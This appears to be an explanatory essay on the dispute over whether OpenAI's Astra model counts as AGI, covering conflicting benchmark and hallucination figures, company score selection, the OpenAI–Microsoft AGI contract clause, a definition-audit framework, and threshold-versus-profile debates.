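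Outside testers also get figures very different from OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Live Science. The two tests must be measuring different things, but readers would need to see OpenAI's questions to tell which is closer to their own use. Brockman could draw on what his own staff had seen Astra do, but most other people had only a table of scores because OpenAI limited the initial release to a small set of organisations.

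Some of those scores changed. Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the published announcement gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different settings to find the highest score. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, at two levels of reasoning effort, so OpenAI seems to have replaced one genuine result with a better one. The difference is trivial, and readers could trace the change only because ARC Prize publishes results for every setting. They can't do the same for the hallucination rate, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2.0% and back.

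METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models raises the same difficulty, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Money and the burden of proof

Huang sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and he promised in his post that 400,000 more would come online. Marcus asked whether this gave Huang a financial reason to declare AGI. It clearly did, but that doesn't determine whether the claim is true, and people with similar interests disagree about the model. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's own chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). The sceptics also have interests at stake. Marcus has made a public bet on his ten items and made the estimates himself, and Forrester sells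 the report that contains its criteria.

It is more useful to ask whether an evaluator set the standard before seeing the result and kept to it. ARC Prize did this by saying in advance that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Huang did not, since according to TechSpot he based his previous declaration on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and this one on a new model.

Halperin suggests watching investors, who lose money if they are wrong. If they expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. He cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. This is evidence about expected growth and only indirectly about ability,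 because a system could match people at most office work without raising growth much, at least for some years, if companies were slow to adopt it.

Evaluators who agree on the definition and the data can still disagree about who has the burden of proof. Chen and colleagues think intelligent behaviour counts as evidence of intelligence unless someone gives a good reason why it should not. Vannacci expects the person claiming AGI to rule out simpler explanations first.

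The same choice can reverse the result of an ordinary test. Suppose that in the accounting test described earlier, the accountants succeed on 80% of 300 tasks and the system on 75%. The 90% confidence interval for the system's true shortfall runs from about zero to 10.6 points. The system fails if the supplier must prove that the shortfall is under 10 points, but passes if the buyer must prove that it is over 10 points. With 1,200 tasks and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points, and the system would pass either way.

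### Astra under five rules

The table applies five decision rules to Astra. The 99% rule is an example of what a cautious employer might require, and the others come from the people and organisations in this dispute or from their definitions.

| Decision rule | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Performs at expert level in many fields, as Chen and colleagues require | Yes | They judged that earlier models already did |
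| Learns new games in no more moves than the median successful player | Yes | 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels with OpenAI's adapter; it fell short on the standard harness |
| Achieves the ten items on the Marcus–Brundage list | No | Marcus estimates one or two |
| Scores at least 99% on multi-step business workflows | No | 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires | Not measured | Nobody has published a comparison with people that covers most such work |

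The most surprising entry is the blank one under OpenAI's own definition. Tech Trenches, a commentator's blog, notes that OpenAI left its own test of economic work out of the launch materials. Live Science reports that Astra placed well below its predecessor on GDPval-AA v2, but that ranking compares models only with one another. If a rule required Astra to beat the median adult on all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties, the result would also be "not measured", because several of the faculties had no good tests when the framework appeared.

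More data could fill these gaps. Enough repeated runs on real work would show how often Astra fails, and a thorough search would find Walsh's childishly easy tasks if they exist. Independent testers with full access could reconcile the hallucination figures. They would also reduce the influence of financial interests, since readers would no longer have to rely on the company's account.

Marcus and Chen can't use test results to decide whether a screenplay belongs on the list, or how many points of bookkeeping skill make up for a point of common sense. Those decisions depend on what the verdict is for. Even with complete data on every job in the economy, nobody could say whether a system met the threshold in OpenAI's Charter until someone chose whether to count occupations, hours or wages. Such data wouldn't resolve the disagreement between Vannacci and Chen either, because both already accept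 that the models behave impressively.

### Who decides: the OpenAI–Microsoft clause

If money depends on the verdict, someone must have the authority to decide it. OpenAI and Microsoft changed their arrangement for deciding three times in seven years, as Willison's collection of their statements shows.

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. Willison points out that an agreement of this kind needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the phrase about economically valuable work in OpenAI's Charter.

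Under a 2023 agreement, according to documents described by the news site The Information in December 2024, AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The word "ability" makes this harder to check than a plain profit figure, because unless the money had already come in, someone would have had to decide whether to believe a forecast.

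In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies had not said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. The contract may have contained criteria, since a joint statement in February 2026 said that "the contractual definition of AGI" remained the same, but the public never saw them. Kapor and Kurzweil published more detailed rules for choosing judges when they bet $20,000 on the Turing test.

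On 27 April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause is no longer in effect, and The Verge concludes the same.

Tech Trenches notes that Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" a little over four months after the payments stopped depending on AGI. One reading is that the April change let him make the claim without risking a legal fight or asking anyone to verify it. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI stood to gain from a finding of AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so an announcement like his could have started a legal fight. But the change also removed OpenAI's largest contractual reason to exaggerate, so the timing does not show that the claim was insincere.

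### Auditing the definition

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones proposes a method for examining such arrangements, called DAF-AGI. He scores a definition on five criteria for how well it could settle a public dispute. He then audits who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it, and who may revise the definition. He compares a definition written by a company with a stake in the verdict to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which is suspect even if it is technically sound.

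He tried the framework on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on task performance supported the claim, but those based on learning efficiency, a profile of mental abilities or levels of capability did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Some of his evidence on learning efficiency is already out of date. It included a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Opus 5 has since reached 90.4%. The framework would have to be applied again to the new evidence, though ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI suggests that the result might not change.

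The audit is the more useful half. It shows that the two companies with the most money at stake in the October 2025 arrangement wrote the definition and could revise it between themselves, and that outsiders could not check the result. The panel was the only independent element, and outsiders did not know how independent it would be. ARC Prize is easier for outsiders to verify because it publishes its scoring rules and testing policy. But it writes, certifies and revises its own benchmark, and it changed the human baseline three weeks after launch.

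Working alone, Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, sorted them into families, scored them and ran the demonstration. He acknowledges that the framework still needs independent users and a check on whether different scorers agree. He also says that his criteria are not neutral, because they express a view of what a public decision requires. Until other people score the same definitions, his rankings are one careful reader's opinion. The audit questions depend much less on his judgement, because there is usually a record of who wrote a definition and who can change it.

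### A single threshold or a profile

Many people in this dispute would rather drop the single threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had once expected a sudden moment of transformation but now saw the first AGI as one point along a series of increasingly useful systems. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for a company to award itself an AGI milestone.

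The best argument for a graded profile comes from how tests of human intelligence work. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AI has largely ignored the definition of general intelligence used in research on human testing. That research defines it as a factor inferred from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Because of this correlation, a single number can summarise a person fairly well. It is a poor summary of a system with uneven abilities, because a high score in mathematics is weak evidence that the system can notice a missing invoice. A profile keeps the information that an average or a yes-or-no verdict throws away, though it gives companies a less impressive result to announce.

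But a contract cannot pay out according to a profile unless it specifies which profile triggers the payment. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI described AGI as part of a continuum while signing a contract that treated it as either achieved or not. A threshold was hard to avoid, because on any given day Microsoft either had the rights or did not. The same is true of safety rules, since a company must at some point decide whether to restrict access to a model. Chen and colleagues are right that any exact line is arbitrary, but so are speed limits and voting ages, which work because people know in advance what they are.

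The two positions conflict less if each decision has its own trigger. A company could publish a full profile of a system and attach separate thresholds to the relevant parts, so that a score on accounting work triggers a contract clause and a score on biological weapons triggers a safeguard. Payments could also change in several steps, so that the parties have less to dispute at each one.

In the same week as Brockman's remarks about AGI, OpenAI designated Astra as the first model to reach the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework and restricted the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios. That threshold concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems. OpenAI could apply it without first deciding whether Astra equals a well-educated adult.

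However, a narrower goal does not help if it is defined only after the work is done. OpenAI aims to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, a goal that could in principle be much easier to verify than AGI. But Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in 2025 that they would "define what that means" when they got there.
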